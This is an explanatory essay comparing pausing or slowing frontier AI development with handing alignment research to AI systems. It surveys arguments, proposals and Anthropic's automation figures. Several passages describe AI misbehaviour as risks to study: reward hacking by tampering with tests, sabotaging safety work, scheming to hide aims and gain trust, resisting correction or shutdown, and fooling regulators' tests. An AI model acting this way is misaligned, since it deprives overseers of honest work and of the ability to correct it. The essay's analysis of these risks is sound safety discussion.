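# Pausing or slowing AI development instead of handing alignment to AI

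## What is being compared: pausing AI development and handing alignment to AI

A pause in AI development is a deliberate, temporary stop to building AI systems more capable than existing ones. Its supporters mostly fear that companies will otherwise build systems that nobody can control. The leading companies are moving towards a different response to the same fear, which is to have AI systems research how to keep later ones safe.

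If developers hand safety research to an AI whose aims differ from theirs, that flaw may pass into every later system, and people may no longer be able to notice it. If developers don't hand it over, they or their governments must do something else, such as pausing development, which has its own dangers. Rivals may ignore a pause, or it may end in a sudden jump in capability, and people will meanwhile go on dying of illnesses that better AI might have helped to cure. Deciding against a handoff therefore requires comparing its dangers with those of the alternative, and the result may differ from one kind of pause to another.

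*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and *misalignment* is a failure to achieve this. Misalignment can arise because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts a very large number of internal values until the system's outputs score well on some measure, but a system can score well for the wrong reason. For example, a coding model rewarded whenever a program passes its tests may learn to write good programs, but it may also learn to tamper with the tests, which earns the same score as long as nobody notices. This is a nuisance in a system that only drafts code for a person to read. Calls for a pause concern *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. Such systems might act on the wrong aims in ways that people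 could not reverse.

### From assistant to handoff

Alignment researchers already give AI a lot of routine work. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) but writes in a personal capacity, lists examples in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* AI systems grade the outputs of other systems during training, label parts of neural networks, and scan models' written reasoning for signs of cheating. *Automated alignment research* means giving AI the whole job: thinking of new ideas, criticising them, choosing and running experiments, and interpreting the results.

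One reason to hand alignment to AI is that human alignment researchers are, in Carlsmith's phrase, "too scarce and slow". The other reason is competition. Companies will use AI labour to make AI more capable whatever safety researchers do, so safety research will fall behind if it stays at human speed.

None of this yet amounts to a *handoff*, the point at which AI systems take over nearly all the work of aligning their successors and the strategic decisions around it. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt calls this "deferring to AIs" and includes managing risks from outside the project. A researcher who asks a model to code an experiment, reads the result and decides what to try next is using it as a fast assistant. After a handoff, the AI decides what to try next, whether the next model is safe to build, and when to build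 it. People may still receive reports, but they no longer check the substance, because there is too much of it or they cannot follow it. Misalignment therefore matters much more after a handoff. One failure that worries Carlsmith is "differential sabotage", in which an AI deliberately does worse work on safety than on other tasks.

How close the companies are to that point can be partly measured. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) that the share had been 1% in March. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. According to Reuters, the company also said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured, and that AI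 collaborated with people on more than 90% of it.

Anthropic said in the same disclosure that about 30,000 AI agents were at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and that it screened every action before the agent carried it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000. People cannot read a billion decisions a month, so screening on this scale has to be largely automatic, which makes the line between a supervised assistant and a handoff less clear in practice than in the definition.

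Anthropic also ran an internal test relevant to the judgement a handoff would require. It compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Much of day-to-day research consists of such choices, so this is a better measure of readiness to direct research than a count of lines of code.

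The one outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's staff estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. Readers cannot rework the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

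### Why time matters even when AI does the research

Carlsmith describes the safety of AI development in terms of three "security factors". *Safety progress* is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. *Capability restraint* is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. Development becomes dangerous when the frontier, meaning the most capable system anyone has built, moves beyond the range of capability that developers know how to make safe. Safety progress widens that range, capability restraint holds back the frontier, and developers need risk evaluation to know how close the frontier is to the limit of the range.

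More capable AI systems speed up the research that produces still more capable systems, and they can also speed up alignment research. Using AI for alignment is an attempt to make alignment research progress faster than capabilities research, or to restrain capabilities research where that isn't possible.

A pause may still be needed even if AI does alignment research quickly, because AI can also speed up the development of new systems. Suppose, using invented figures, that the next generation of AI takes twelve months to build and the alignment work needed to make it safe takes eighteen. Developers would have to delay the new generation by six months. If AI labour doubles the speed of both, the new generation takes six months and the alignment work takes nine, which still requires a delay of three months. If development doubles in speed but alignment research proves hard to automate and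 gains none, the delay grows to twelve months. As Carlsmith puts it, even if AIs do most or all of the alignment work, "it still matters how much time they have."

Whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research depends partly on how companies divide their *compute*, the computing power used to train and run AI. Reuters reported that in a sample week in July 2026, safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research, and 12% of the compute used for research that AI itself carried out. The company called these figures conservative because it counted work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally. Even so, most of the labour AI added went to capability research, which a pause would restrain.

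Capability restraint varies in strength. A *pause* stops frontier development for a time, a *slowdown* lowers its pace, and a *halt* stops it with no date for resuming. All three allow people to use AI as a supervised assistant. A pause or slowdown also allows for handing alignment to AI later, and some supporters want one for that purpose.

### From the 2023 letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which thousands of people signed. It called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Later that year Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism organised a debate on pausing AI among people who already thought AI dangerous. The participants disagreed about what "pause" meant, and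 the organisers could not find anyone to argue for the letter's proposal. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, concluded that the letter was a compromise that people had signed to show support for one of the stronger positions behind it.

By 2026 discussion of a pause had shifted from training runs in general to the automation of AI research, and some AI companies had joined in. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. According to The Decoder, Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. Fortune (2026) overstated this when it described the essay as urging an industry-wide pause.

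On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier companies made a similar request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch, as reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later had 1,386. They include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

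The signatories argued that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added in a personal comment that the idea works only if it is international and that a bad implementation could make things worse. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but Amodei went further in September and called for developers to coordinate on a slower pace.

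### Kinds of pause

The word "pause" doesn't specify who would stop, what they would stop doing, or when they would resume. Most objections to a pause apply only to some versions of it. The table lists four positions from Alexander's review of the 2023 debate, with Carlsmith's preferred arrangement in the last row.

| Proposal | Who stops | What stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pause (the 2023 letter) | All AI companies | Training of systems above a set level | A date |
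| "Surgical" pause | The leading company, or several together | Frontier development, shortly before it becomes dangerous | Rivals catching up |
| Regulatory pause | Companies in participating countries | New frontier models without a regulator's approval | Approval |
| Total stop | Every country | All frontier development | Nothing fixed |
| Staged restraint (Carlsmith) | Ideally every frontier developer | The next step in capability | A safety standard, applied afresh at each step |

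A single company can stop without permission, inspectors or a treaty. Carlsmith separates "burning a lead", in which a company that is ahead uses its head start to work on safety, from dropping out of the race, in which it stops even though it will fall behind. A company with a four-month lead can burn it for only four months, and when a company drops out, the others continue. A government can stop every company on its territory by law, which Carlsmith thinks is comparatively realistic because states already demand detailed safety cases for nuclear power and airliners, but foreign developers can still continue. Stopping them too requires an agreement that includes both the United States and China, or a coalition strong enough to impose one. The hard questions about cheating, inspection and the use of force arise almost entirely in this last case, as does the worry that whoever runs the scheme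 would hold too much power.

The choice of what to stop matters just as much. The 2023 debate was mostly about large training runs, such as those using more compute than GPT-4, with governments monitoring the specialised chips that such runs require. Limiting these runs would not stop progress in algorithms or chip production. Researchers would keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed limit would restrain less each year. Factories would keep making chips, which could create an *overhang*, unused capability that developers could realise quickly once the restriction ended. A government could also restrict chip production and algorithmic research, but algorithmic research is hard to police because it needs little visible equipment, and a broad ban on it would prohibit much of the alignment research that the pause was meant to make time for.

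A ban on deployment, the release of new models to users, would still let a company build those models and use them internally, which is where automated AI research takes place. But it would keep them from hospitals and from the people who defend computer networks. A ban on new training runs would have nearly the opposite effect at first, because existing models would stay on sale and users would lose only future improvements.

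A pause could end on a fixed date or when developers meet a safety standard. A fixed date is easy to agree on but has no connection with whether the alignment work is finished. A safety standard can be tied to that work, but someone must write it, and someone must judge whether a developer has met it and may take the next step. Carlsmith would let the standard change with circumstances, for example if unapproved projects were catching up, and he warns against demanding something like formal proof, because other catastrophes could happen during the wait. A regulator may also be too strict or too easily fooled. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, while others feared that a deceptive AI could pass a regulator's tests.

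A halt with no end date doesn't require anyone to certify that a system is safe, but it is hard to sustain. According to Alexander's review, even a total stop would delay dangerous AI by perhaps a few decades, because training methods and ordinary computers would keep improving until someone could train a dangerous system on a machine that no government could plausibly ban.

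## The case for halting development and never handing alignment to AI

Some researchers accept that a halt with no end date would be hard to sustain but want one anyway, because they expect AI built with current methods to kill everyone. Many of them work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began with technical research on alignment and, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), turned towards policy and public communication from mid-2023. Its best-known figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, set out the position in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want governments to stop the development of *superintelligence*, AI that outperforms people at practically every kind of thinking. They would leave alignment to human researchers, perhaps ones whose intelligence has been enhanced.

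### Why an AI should not be the one to solve alignment

Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Advocates of a halt argue that an AI able to work this out would have to understand minds better than today's researchers do, and foresee how a mind cleverer than its own might evade restrictions. The same abilities would help it deceive its developers and evade its own restrictions. The developers would therefore have to trust it before it had given them a way to make such systems trustworthy. A weaker AI would be safer to use, but on this view it would be no better at the problem than the people who are stuck on it.

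Many supporters of automated alignment research think a weaker AI would be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) recommends slowing down first and handing over later. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he imagined a billion honest AI researchers with human ability, thinking a hundred times faster than people, and said they could plausibly solve alignment in a few years. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem needs better researchers than humanity has ever had. If so, a billion researchers of ordinary human ability may not help.

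Developers could still use an AI they didn't trust if they could check its answers. This works well in mathematics, because a program can check a formal proof line by line, whoever wrote it. But nobody can yet state "this system will do what we intend" precisely enough to prove it. Developers can test an alignment proposal on weaker systems, but a superintelligence would have options that those systems lacked. Kokotajlo concedes much of this. He told Rodriguez and Cox that an AI which knows its aims are wrong might hide them until it no longer needs to, so developers can't simply test for the worst failures.

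In a response to AI 2040 that Zvi collected in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares predicts that even without sabotage, people and AIs working on alignment together will converge on wrong answers. He suspects that the honest answer is to back off from superintelligence as long as developers use anything like modern methods, and he doubts that people would listen. If an AI did give that answer, a company that had spent years preparing for the next system could ask again, or ask another model, until it got a plan that let it continue.

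Most engineers can learn from their mistakes. When a bridge falls down, its designers find out why, and the next bridge is better. But a superintelligence with the wrong aims would have a reason to stop people from correcting it, to protect those aims, and by definition it would be better at planning than they are. Developers would learn whether their alignment method worked by applying it to a system they could no longer switch off. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control, probably ending in human extinction, as the default outcome if superintelligence arrives soon.

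The argument is strongest against a jump from present systems straight to superintelligence. If each generation of AI were only slightly more capable than the last, developers could run many partial tests and fix the problems they found. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that at some point an AI becomes able to take over, and no test on an earlier system can show what that AI will do once it has the choice. That seems right, but it leaves open how much the earlier tests would reveal, and the case against ever handing alignment to AI depends heavily on that.

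### What people would do with the time

If alignment is too hard for today's best scientists, a halt that only gives them more time may achieve little. Yudkowsky and Soares propose using the time to make some people more intelligent than any living genius, and then having those people solve alignment. Carlsmith calls this "pause and enhance". Kokotajlo also thinks that a decade of research by humans alone probably wouldn't be enough, but he concludes that AI has to help.

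Enhancing adults would be quickest if it worked. In the online discussion of AI 2040, someone asked about an earlier article that argued gene editing could make adults significantly more intelligent. A co-author replied that the article had been far too optimistic, and that the idea needs big breakthroughs both in editing genes and in delivering the edits to the brain. Another commenter pointed out that many connections in the adult brain are already fixed, so genes that matter for intelligence may have most of their effect in childhood. Brain-computer implants also got little support, even from people who favour enhancement.

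Altering embryos looks more feasible to them. The author who had given up on quick results in adults thought it was quite likely to work within a couple of decades. A second enthusiast thought it would very likely raise intelligence by two standard deviations, or about 30 IQ points, in the first generation, and quite possibly by three to six. Both want the technology to succeed, and nobody has tested their predictions on children. If the technique took fifteen years to develop and the first children needed another twenty-five to grow up and become researchers, they would start work on alignment forty years into the halt.

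Carlsmith expects any plan that relies on enhancing biological brains to take more than a decade. Scientists must get the enhancement to work, produce the enhanced people, and then wait while those people do the research. AI could speed up the biology, but the enhanced researchers would still think at the speed of a biological brain, and there would be few of them.

*Whole brain emulation* would avoid that bottleneck. It means copying the structure of a particular human brain into a computer in enough detail to reproduce the person's abilities and motives. An emulated researcher could run faster than a living one, and its operators could copy it. Carlsmith thinks science is still a long way from emulations that people could trust as they trust humans, though he gives no date. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem, so a large increase in effort could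 change the outlook. Recent studies suggest that a map of the brain's connections may be enough to recover some of its behaviour, but a commenter on AI 2040 argued that reproducing what the neurons do is much harder than making the map. AI could help, but Carlsmith expects slow laboratory experiments to make emulation take longer than building capable automated alignment researchers. Emulations also need a lot of computing power, so a halt that destroyed most of the world's chips would make them harder to run.

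Carlsmith has doubts about enhancement beyond the delay. People far more intelligent than everyone else might seize power for much the same reasons an AI might, and their values could differ from other people's. They might also eventually have to experiment on real AI systems, and then someone would have to decide whether those systems were safe, as in any other plan. A variant avoids this by having emulations make themselves more intelligent in careful steps instead of building a new kind of mind, but each version must still keep the values of the one before it.

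### Plan S

The AI Futures Project included a shutdown, called Plan S, among the alternatives to its main plan, Plan A. Its authors don't recommend Plan S. According to Zvi, they sympathise with the idea but think the agreement would be unstable and hard to get support for. One of them nevertheless told a critic in the AI Futures Project discussion that they had included Plan S because it was a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks that attempting it might produce evidence alarming enough to make world leaders switch to Plan S, which he thinks has a chance.

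A reader asked why Plan S left out human intelligence enhancement. An author replied that he had only sketched the alternatives, that the subject upsets people, and that he thought enhancement less important than its supporters do. He said the world could spend a few decades preparing for superintelligence in other ways, such as improving public reasoning, developing reliable lie detectors, or making developers prove that their systems are safe. He added that enhancement might make matters worse, since many employees of the leading AI companies are already very intelligent and smarter people might simply build superintelligence sooner.

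The reader thought these alternatives were much weaker. He argued that if everyone were three standard deviations less intelligent, nobody would have noticed that superintelligence was dangerous, so a population three standard deviations smarter would probably see options that nobody can see now. The author hadn't realised that the reader meant the whole population. He thought it almost impossible to raise everyone's intelligence that much within 30 years, and very unlikely even within 60.

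Yudkowsky and Soares need a group of exceptional researchers, not a more intelligent public, so that estimate doesn't count against their plan. The author's worry about who those researchers would work for does apply to it, and a halt would have to stay in force even after the researchers grew up. The reader suspected that the real disagreement was over how hard alignment is. He thought it might be as far beyond present science as a moon landing was beyond the ancient Greeks. Someone who believes that will think a few decades of better institutions wouldn't be enough.

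### Barnett and Scher's four scenarios

A person can favour a halt without believing in enhancement. Barnett and Scher, of MIRI's technical governance team, argue for one by comparing four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. The ratings in the table are their own judgements of how much risk each response involves. "Lock-in" means that harmful conditions become permanent, for example under a stable world dictatorship.

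| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop frontier AI, then stop it together | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies carry on with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
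| Threat of Sabotage | Countries slow one another down by threatening to sabotage rival projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher reject the national project because too much has to go right. The United States would have to stay ahead of its rivals and turn its lead into decisive power without starting a war, losing control of the AI or letting someone at home use it to seize the government. Light-Touch resembles the present, and they expect it to end once governments see how much AI matters to their armies and economies. Until then, companies would keep releasing powerful models that anyone can download. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic that defensive technology would keep up with attackers, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. Mutual sabotage works only while countries can see into one another's projects. Each project's security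 would have to keep out terrorists but still let in foreign spies, and they doubt that this balance would last.

Barnett and Scher's preferred path has two parts. The *Off Switch* is the set of laws, institutions and monitoring tools that would let the world stop frontier AI if it decided to. They argue that people who doubt the danger of misalignment should want one too, since it would help against terrorism. The *Halt* is a worldwide moratorium that would use these tools, and Scher and colleagues have since drafted a treaty for one. It would last until researchers had justified confidence that they could continue without catastrophe, which might take decades. Barnett and Scher expect a more mature field to develop the technology eventually, so their position is less absolute than "never build it".

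The comparison favours the Halt partly because its low risk ratings assume that countries have agreed to a moratorium and are keeping it. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of getting there separately, among the drawbacks, where they also admit that a Halt is "not a complete strategy". A reader who thinks that an agreement would probably fail, and that countries might fight over enforcing it, would rate the risk of war higher. The ratings make a good case for building the Off Switch, but a weaker one for relying on the Halt.

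### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

US Senator Bernie Sanders announced a proposal to permanently ban superintelligence on 3 September 2026, and he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

Sanders and Casar's bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The bill would pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set safety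 rules and begun reviewing models. It would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

Most plans for automated alignment research rely on AI about as capable as a good human researcher, well short of what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by superintelligence. The permanent ban would still cover such a system if it matched humans across many kinds of work. Developers could use less general systems as assistants once the regulator had approved them.

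Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that some violations of the bill could bring up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Congress had not passed it by early December, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

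### Whether a halt could last

Permanently preventing superintelligence would require a ban that doesn't weaken over time. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, in Astral Codex Ten, explains why AI 2040 proposes using any agreement within a decade or two. Arms control treaties tend to lapse. The START agreements between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country could also hide some chips. AI 2040 estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of chips, and that a secret project using those chips could become dangerous after somewhat more than a decade. Meanwhile, chips and training methods would keep improving.

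Carlsmith is fairly confident that a large coalition could prevent dangerous AI for a few years, and perhaps for a good deal longer, but he doubts it could do so for decades. He thinks giving up superintelligence for good would be a serious mistake and "won't be an available option" anyway. His doubt that a halt could last for decades is a serious problem for pause and enhance in particular, because the halt would have to last until the enhanced researchers grew up, and most of those years come after the point at which he expects restraint to weaken.

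Supporters of a halt answer that governments could make it much harder to undo. One commenter on AI 2040 proposed that the United States, China and their allies destroy many existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the specialised machines that print their circuits, and disperse the engineers who know how to build them. He estimated that even a country racing at full speed would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train a leading model, giving others time to revive the agreement. China's attempt to build its own circuit-printing machines gives this estimate some support. Another commenter said the effort began around 2019, and cited reports that China had a prototype in 2025 and aimed to make working chips with it by 2028. But China made this progress while foreign companies were trying to keep the technology from it, so a determined government could probably do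 it again.

One AI 2040 author thought that dismantling the industry might be as good as the main plan, but he worried that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country a much greater advantage if nobody else had any. A commenter replied that spies would probably find such a project, that the chips would mostly wear out after about five years, and that governments willing to destroy their own factories would be willing to bomb someone else's.

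Others rely on the world improving during a halt. The same commenter hoped that by 2126 the great powers might get on as well as France and Germany do now, and would then handle AI more carefully. In *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, an opponent of any handoff within the next decade or so asked why campaigners didn't push for Plan S immediately. The answer was that a deal against all AI progress couldn't last for millennia. Yudkowsky and Soares need a halt to last several decades rather than millennia, or less if emulation arrives early. They compare the effort required to the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised at least 60 million people. Fear helped countries do that much in six years, but a halt would require them to stay frightened for much longer, and of something the halt itself had prevented.

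## The case for handing over alignment without waiting

A halt that lapsed would leave the alignment problem to whoever resumed development, perhaps with less warning than people have now. The opposite approach is to let AI take over alignment as soon as it can do the work. The case for this rests on two claims, that AI could do the work well and that a pause would make catastrophe more likely, and few authors hold both. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has made a detailed case for the first claim, but he would like more time before AI takes over. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued for the second in 2023, but she didn't propose a handoff like his.

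### What AI would do, and how fast

In the handoff Greenblatt describes, AI would deal with outside dangers, such as a rival's misaligned AI or a terrorist's biological weapon, and with its own successors. People would still make the decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the world in the long run. The AI would therefore have to be *corrigible*, meaning it follows the orders of a chosen group, is honest with them, and lets them change it or shut it down. The handoff could be partial at first. If an AI were good at research but poor at strategy, people could keep deciding strategy until a later AI was better at it.

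The main advantage of handing over alignment early is speed. Greenblatt expects an AI with roughly the ability of a top human expert to run more than 30 times faster than a person. He imagines up to hundreds of thousands of copies, each working at perhaps 50 times human speed for months. Suppose a company is three months ahead of a more reckless rival. If its researchers insist on understanding everything the AI does, the work can go only as fast as they can follow it. Handing the work over after two months would let each copy do about four years' work in the month that remains. Experiments would still take time and compute, but Greenblatt expects extra thinking to help alignment more than it helps capability research.

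Refusing to hand over alignment may not avoid much risk. Companies have strong commercial reasons to let AI run their capability research, and a company that does so is already trusting the AI with its most dangerous work. Greenblatt argues that such a company has taken on most of the risk of a handoff, and that it could greatly reduce the danger by also getting the AI to do good safety work. He worries that companies will instead use the AI to train a more powerful model, because that sounds less frightening than putting an existing one in charge.

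### Why he would hand over to a weaker AI

Greenblatt thinks the safest AI to hand alignment work to is one only slightly more capable than the work requires. A more capable AI is more likely to *scheme*, that is, to hide its own aims while pretending to share its developers'. Its work is also harder for people to judge during training, and it would do more damage if someone stole it or used it to seize power.

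One objection is that a more capable AI would finish sooner. Greenblatt replies that people will need at least a few months to prepare for the handoff, however capable the AI is. If the AI then works 20 times faster than people, raising that to 500 times saves little of the total time. The first AI can also do the equivalent of years of human thinking about whether to build a more capable successor and hand over to it.

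A more serious difficulty is that the minimum capability needed might be high. Alignment research involves questions with little data, so an AI may need to learn from a few examples as efficiently as the best human experts do. But an AI that learned so efficiently could train on far more material than anyone can study in a lifetime, and might quickly become superhuman at most things. In that case there would be no weak AI able to take over the research. Greenblatt guesses that such efficient learning isn't necessary, but he isn't confident, and he says the possibility that it is makes a handoff substantially less attractive relative to the alternatives.

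### What must be true of the first AI

Greenblatt broadly aims for an AI that would handle the situation about as well as a varied group of fairly virtuous human safety researchers. He admits nobody knows exactly what would be enough. The table lists his main conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| No scheming | The AI has no hidden plan to gain power |
| Corrigibility | It accepts correction and shutdown by the people officially in charge |
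| Effort on uncheckable work | It tries as hard on vague questions as on tasks that people can score |
| Judgement | It matches top human experts at safety research, strategy and foreseeing problems |
| Stability | It keeps these qualities through the equivalent of years or decades of work, and still endorses its values after reflecting on them |

Commercial pressure will supply part of this, because customers want an AI that follows instructions and complain when it doesn't. They have less reason to pay for good judgement on questions where nobody finds out who was right. According to Greenblatt, commercial pressure does nothing to remove scheming, since a scheming AI that is waiting for its chance looks at least as good to customers as an honest one.

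Critics object that human experts disagree so much about AI safety that nobody could know what good judgement on it looks like. Greenblatt mostly rejects this. He thinks judgement comparable to Kokotajlo's or Soares's would probably be good enough, although the two disagree about a great deal, and that poorer judgement might only make the work several times slower. He adds that human alignment researchers would have the same disagreements. This is a fair reply to anyone who would leave the work to today's researchers, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who want much better researchers.

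### Whether a good AI would make better ones

The first AI doesn't have to be perfect if it can build a better successor. Greenblatt calls this hoped-for situation a "Basin of Good Deference", because a ball placed anywhere inside a basin rolls towards the bottom. An AI in the basin is aligned and wise enough to notice some of its own faults, correct them in its successor, and refuse to build that successor too soon. The successor can then do the same even better. An AI outside the basin might pass its faults on, or build something more capable than it knows how to align.

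The idea explains why Greenblatt is hopeful about even a short lead. He guesses that with a good first system and about a month's head start, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. They could also gain time by negotiating with foreign rivals, sabotaging them, or persuading governments to act. But he isn't certain that the basin exists, and he thinks it may be very hard to reach. Keeping each generation trustworthy might take almost no extra work, or it might take ten times as much work as making it more capable, in which case a month's lead would run out very quickly.

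Greenblatt defends an immediate handoff only for developers who have run out of time. He says a hurried handoff "poses huge risks" and buying more time for safety work would be "highly preferable". He expects testing an AI's alignment and judgement to be "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months, and much easier if a slower pace or a coordinated pause gives them a few years. If governments were willing to wait for decades, he would slow everything down, or perhaps pause immediately and work on options such as brain emulation.

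### Belrose's case against a pause

In her essay for the 2023 debate described earlier, Belrose argued that governments rarely ban a technology, so supporters of a pause should have to show that it would clearly do more good than harm. She expected it to do more harm, for three reasons.

The first concerned alignment research. Belrose thought that alignment researchers, like other engineers, learn mainly from their mistakes. A pause would have limited them to GPT-4 and weaker models, and she thought they would have learned little from these because developers could already align them fairly well. She compared this to the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general AI to study and mostly worked on theory. In her opinion, they produced little of use and some misleading ideas that later work had to undo.

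She also feared that an overhang would cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended. Developers would then have no well-tested AI close enough in ability to the new one to help them align it. Belrose thought nearly all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from such jumps.

Her third reason was that development would move out of sight. She expected countries outside the pause to attract investment and the least cautious researchers, who could often switch employers without leaving home. Illegal laboratories in the pausing countries would rent computers abroad. As the outsiders caught up, governments would come under pressure to lift the restrictions all at once, making a sudden jump more likely, and some might be tempted to attack a rival's data centres. She doubted countries would agree to a global pause, and she feared that an authority strong enough to enforce one could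 become a permanent tyranny.

Another contributor to the debate complained that Belrose was attacking a plan nobody had proposed. He wanted temporary limits while governments negotiated lasting international rules, so the restrictions would never all disappear at once. Belrose asked what would happen if the negotiations failed, a question that applies to any country that pauses first and hopes for an agreement later.

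### What has changed since 2023

A pause today would leave researchers with much better models than GPT-4, both to assist them and to study. They still couldn't experiment on the next generation, but Belrose's comparison with the years before GPT-3 is now much less convincing.

Belrose also assumed that progress would be gradual unless a pause disrupted it, because each increase in computing power brings a smaller improvement. Since then, judging by METR's estimate for Anthropic, AI has begun to speed up AI research, so development could accelerate without a pause. If jumps are the main danger, as she thought, this is a reason to slow automated AI research, provided the slowdown doesn't itself cause a jump.

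The politics has changed less. Many employees of the leading AI companies now want governments to prepare for a slower pace, but the United States and China have not agreed to a pause. Belrose's warning about countries that don't join a pause therefore still applies.

In her case against pausing, Belrose also argued that a secret plan to harm people does nothing to improve an AI's score in training, so training would tend to remove it. That premise matters to the case for handoff too. Greenblatt thinks training might instead reinforce such a plan, because an AI that has one would try to score well so that people trust it. If he is right, good results in training can't settle whether an AI is safe to put in charge.

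### Whether AI might judge better than people

Another argument for handoff rests on the failings of the people now in charge. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) expects AI to make better decisions than people because it could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous philosophy blogger, wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. The essay argues that evolution shaped people without regard to morality, whereas developers can deliberately train an AI to be honest and compassionate. It also argues that nearly every past society did things that later ones found appalling, and that ours probably does too. People might, for example, create enormous numbers of conscious digital minds and ignore their suffering.

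Bentham's Bulldog wants to hand over more to AI than Greenblatt does. Greenblatt would have AI solve the safety problem and leave people to decide what kind of future they want. Bentham's Bulldog would let AI decide that too, and change its own values if it found good moral reasons to. One objection is that this takes away people's right to govern themselves. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already delegate decisions to politicians, and that people could keep control of the solar system while AI decided what to do with the rest of space. The comparison with politicians is weak because voters can remove a bad government at the next election but might not be able to remove an AI.

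The essay also doesn't support handing over straight away. It is about whether to hand over, not when, although it warns that measures to prevent a handoff soon could stop one from ever happening. Its conditions include strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming, stable preferences, and a record of good decisions in less important matters, such as running a company. It supports transferring most decisions only to AIs with "immense cognitive superiority", whereas Greenblatt wants to hand over before AI reaches that level.

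Wei Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, has an equally low opinion of human judgement but concludes that people should wait. Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, says that humans are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, don't realise how bad they are, and are easily misled by flattery or a plausible argument. He thinks this makes it unsafe for humans to build or oversee powerful AI, or for its values to be modelled on theirs. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI reasons better than the best humans, but on Dai's view the philosophers might be wrong.

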